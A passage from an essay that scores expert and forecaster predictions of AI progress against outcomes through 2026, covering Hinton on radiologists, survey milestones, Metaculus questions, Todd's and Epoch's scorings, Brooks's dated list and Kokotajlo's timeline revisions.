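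People may also disagree about when human-level AI has arrived. A machine that proves famous theorems but can't clean a hotel room would meet some of the surveys' definitions but not others. The Forecasting Research Institute deals with this by letting a majority of its panel decide. This guarantees a verdict, but it means panellists are partly forecasting one another's opinions.

Experts get little chance to improve at these predictions. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research showing that experts do best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI faces a single case and may wait decades for an answer. Armstrong and Sotala thought people were fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning steady work of a known kind, but bad at predicting insight. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis,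 which Alpöge and Claude proved fourteen years later. Armstrong and Sotala had asked how anyone could estimate when it would be solved, and suggested that its age hinted that a solution wasn't close.

Formal models still rely on intuition, since somebody has to decide how much insight is still missing. Grace and colleagues list models whose median dates range from 2052 to after 3000, with the latest from a model based on insights.

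Forecasts about the next year or two can be scored quickly, but so far they haven't shown whose longer forecasts to trust. In Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

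## Have later experts expected too much or too little?

Nobody can fully score forecasts of human-level AI yet, but many narrower predictions that experts have made since 2016 can already be checked. Experts tended to predict dates that were too early for AI replacing workers and too late for AI passing tests and proving theorems.

### Hinton's advice to radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural nets did much to make today's AI possible, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now". He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off the edge of a cliff but hasn't looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

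Many radiologists replied that Hinton had misunderstood their job. Besides reading images, they advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs, and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, said that AI wouldn't replace radiologists, but that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't".

By 2025 American hospitals were offering a record number of training posts in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. US regulators had cleared hundreds of AI programs for use in the field. Most do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a radiologist looks at that scan first. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

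That defence has some merit, since programs now match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as finding signs of cancer on a mammogram. But it doesn't justify his advice, which made sense only if reading images was nearly all of a radiologist's job. American doctors who ignored Hinton and began specialist training in 2016 finished in about 2021, as his five years ran out, and had no trouble finding work. His ten years are now ending too, and hospitals still need radiologists.

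### What company leaders promised

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's prediction as a miss. By August 2026 the site had settled five of the 12 predictions it follows. The only hit was the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other three misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code.

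One hit in five is weak evidence about company leaders in general, because the site deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions". Some of its verdicts are also debatable. Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and programmers did begin handing whole tasks to coding agents that year.

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, or by September 2025. In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. If Amodei was talking about companies like his own, he was about a year too early. That is a large error for a six-month forecast, but small compared with Simon's thirty-year error on chess. Musk's prediction was false, and it remains false a year later if "smarter" covers everything that people can do.

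### Milestones in the surveys

The surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace led also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the answers from 2016 and 2022 with what AI had done by 2023. Each date below is the year by which the median respondent gave AI an even chance of doing the task. The outcome for the theorem comes from 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points.

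| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Prove a theorem fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
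| Beat the best people at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

In 2023, the forecasts researchers had made in 2016 looked very good, because about as many of their dates were too early as too late. The forecasts from 2022 looked very poor, because machines had achieved nine tasks before the median date researchers gave and none after it. Researchers had given eight of those nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

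Some of the 2022 errors concerned tasks that AI had already done, such as playing poker, and respondents may have assumed they were being asked about something harder. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it could do five tasks on the list that no AI had done before. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that respondents in both surveys chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, as people may also do with human-level AI. This habit could make one survey look very accurate and the next very inaccurate. The evidence partly supports him. Over the six years between the surveys, the median task's predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had given the same waiting time in both surveys, and not at all if they had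 given the same date.

The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. They thought *Angry Birds* would be the easiest, but AI still had not mastered it in 2023.

Experts' largest errors were about mathematics. The median date for AI to prove a publishable theorem was forty years too late in the 2016 survey and eleven years too late in the 2022 survey. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

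### The Metaculus tournament

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus tested whether people who practise forecasting and could win prize money for it would do better. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser studied the early predictions, commissioned it in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

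Prieto looked at where each true value fell within the range that forecasters had thought likely. If the forecasters were unbiased, true values should fall in the upper half of that range about as often as in the lower half. Across all the questions combined, they did. But forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, which are standard tests of particular skills, and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of AI papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices.

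Prieto himself doubts that these results show AI improving faster than people expect while the world takes less notice than they expect, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. One measured the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT appeared or soon afterwards, so they can't show how well forecasters predicted what followed.

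The forecasters did only a little better than if they had given every possible answer equal probability. About 70% of their forecasts beat that baseline, but their average score was 0.7, below the 2.17 average for similar questions across all subjects on the site. The AI questions may have been harder. Forecasts about two years ahead were no worse than those less than a year ahead, which is surprising if AI is hard to predict because of how far ahead forecasters must look.

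### The Riemann hypothesis "at 2035"

After Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, wrote that forecasters had "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) traces the 2035 date to a Metaculus question about when someone would settle the hypothesis. He adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before the proof.

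The Metaculus date of 2035 was a median, so the forecasters thought the hypothesis about as likely to fall before then as after. A median also gives a rough yearly chance if we assume that the chance is the same every year. For example, a median wait of nine years gives 1 − 2^(−1/9), or about 7% a year.

| Basis of the forecast | Median date for a solution | Implied chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
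| How long notable conjectures usually last | A century away | 0.7% |
| A Metaculus question with 21 forecasters, November 2025 | December 2059 | 2% |
| The main Metaculus question, July 2026 | The 2040s | 3–5% |
| The main Metaculus question, November 2026 | 2035 | 7% |

The first row uses AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which found that half of the notable conjectures open at any time are still open a century later. By that pattern, a conjecture's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will stay open. Armstrong and Sotala suggested otherwise about this conjecture in 2012. The pattern comes from a time when only people proved theorems, so it was a poor guide to 2026.

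Something with a 7% chance happens one time in fourteen, so the last forecast wasn't absurd by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also points out that many Metaculus users don't update their numbers, so an up-to-date median would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. The shift from the 2040s to 2035 in four months is more worrying. Good forecasters change their estimates when they get news, but if they can expect the next piece of news to push the date earlier again, they should have moved it already.

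Claude did worse than the crowd. In a forecast that Mowshowitz reprints, it gave a proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Yet even a steady 7% a year comes to about 0.8% over 40 days. After the proof, bettors took less than a week to raise the odds that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be settled before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the earlier odds were too low and the change was an overreaction.

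Not every forecast about mathematics was too late. On the Metaculus question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%. Given OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, their Brier penalty is 0.18, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But forecasts on the site differed. In November 2025 a smaller group there gave a median date of September 2031 for the next such solution, and only a 25% chance of one before October 2028.

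### Todd's scoring of eighteen months

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' AI forecasts with what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers roughly the eighteen months after March 2025, when he published an article arguing that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. He checked the numbers in that article first, then forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

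| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
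| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, though higher than most other panellists'. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by December 2027, which resulted in a Brier penalty of 0.86.

He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that if a leader says something will happen in six months, it will take six to eighteen. Amodei's prediction about code fits that rule, at the very end of the range.

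Todd attributes part of his error to extending a straight line when growth is exponential, a mistake Shannon warned about in 1963. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The ranking is less reliable than the numbers. The panel answered fixed questions, while company leaders mostly choose what to predict and how vaguely to put it, so comparing them takes a lot of judgement. The forecasts in the table also aren't independent tests, because the same improvements in models raised all the scores. They cover a single period of fast progress, and the superforecasters might rank first in a slow one. Todd also has a stake in the result because critics had accused him of believing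 company hype, though he was open about his own misses.

Epoch AI's scoring of forecasts for 2025 shows more mixed results. The median forecaster expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, where the forecast was 88% and the best model reached 81%.

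These forecasters had entered a survey about AI progress, so they probably followed the field closely. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025. Some respondents answered after this news and gave much higher numbers. Their accuracy shows that people can extend a trend for a year once they have seen its direction, but it doesn't show that they can predict a sudden jump.

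*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman within about three years, has predicted progress too early on most technical measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the measures they could quantify was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months in reality. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

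### A sceptic's dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every January since. He wrote it partly to counter what he saw as hype, and for many items he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year. It counts as correct even if the technology never arrives, so his record can look good for years without being much help in judging when to expect something.

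Self-driving taxis make the fairest comparison, because optimists gave dates for them too. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none, so his forecast was too early to be useful to investors. Brooks had predicted that it would take until at least 2032 for a driverless taxi service to carry passengers between any two points they chose, even within a limited part of a major American city. Waymo opened such a service to everybody in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has objected that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, so he may not accept that his prediction was wrong. By the ordinary meaning of "driverless", his date was about eight years too late.

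Other predictions on Brooks's list are still unresolved. For example, he didn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Like most of the pioneers, he gave no probabilities, so Brier scores can't be calculated for his predictions.

Brooks’s latest argument, in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026), gives no date. He acknowledges that neural nets and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, have had "tremendous success after success", but warns that their progress may stall, as that of steam power did. Engineers first used steam power widely in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It later transformed factories, railways and shipping, but around 1900 it stopped being the best answer to new problems.

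This argument is a sensible reason to keep working on alternatives, as Brooks wants people to do. It doesn't help with timing, as he admits when he writes that nobody knows how far current methods can go. Someone who made the same argument against steam in 1838, when steamships began crossing oceans profitably, would have been right eventually, but about sixty years early.

### The revisions of 2026

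Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has often revised his forecasts publicly, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his previous forecasts. The dates in the table are only roughly comparable because they refer to different events.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's even chance |
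|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | An intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | Human-level AI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | Human-level AI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lose all its human programmers | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that does research better than the best human team | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

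The dates moved later through 2025 because progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved them earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing mainly new measurements of the length of programming tasks AI could complete. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August moved the dates only slightly earlier.

The big change came less than three months later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026. They all now think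 that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They were right to take a surprise of that size seriously, but they relied mostly on one estimate. METR's estimate covered a single company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The group's other methods, such as extending recent trends in straight lines, mostly give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Some of these methods also depend on people's own reports of how much AI helps them.

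Other forecasters moved the same way. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher had already raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, after seeing AI complete very large programming jobs. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several more people who reconsidered after the METR report, and many sceptics who didn't. When forecasters all react to the same report, their forecasts aren't independent evidence that superhuman AI will arrive soon.

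### From benchmarks to everything else

Being right about benchmarks doesn't seem to make someone right about AI's wider effects, or the reverse. Todd badly underestimated benchmark scores, but he and most other forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on economic output and employment by late 2026. A forecaster who had predicted the scores perfectly might easily have predicted mass unemployment. Epoch AI also couldn't tell from forecasters' accuracy about 2025 whose longer forecasts to trust.

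Many people had assumed that a machine able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics could do nearly anything else, and the founders of AI had made a similar assumption about chess. In October 2024 a reporter asked some mathematicians if they cared whether a person or an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied that an AI that could do it "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems", as quoted in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Two years later such an AI existed, and it still couldn't do all the work that people do.

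Deep Blue's skill at chess was of no use for building a better Deep Blue, but skill at mathematics may help improve AI. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Häggström agrees, and thinks mathematics has much in common with AI research. If they are right, success in mathematics is evidence about general AI even though proving theorems is a narrow skill, because a machine that speeds up AI research would help AI gain every other ability sooner. If the hard part of AI research is choosing which questions to ask, or judging results that no program can check, the proof is much weaker evidence.

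The boldest version of this argument will soon be testable. If no AI outdoes top experts at virtually every task by the start of 2028, a forecaster who gave such an AI a 35% chance of arriving by then will receive a Brier penalty of 0.12, and one who gave it a 65% chance will receive 0.42.
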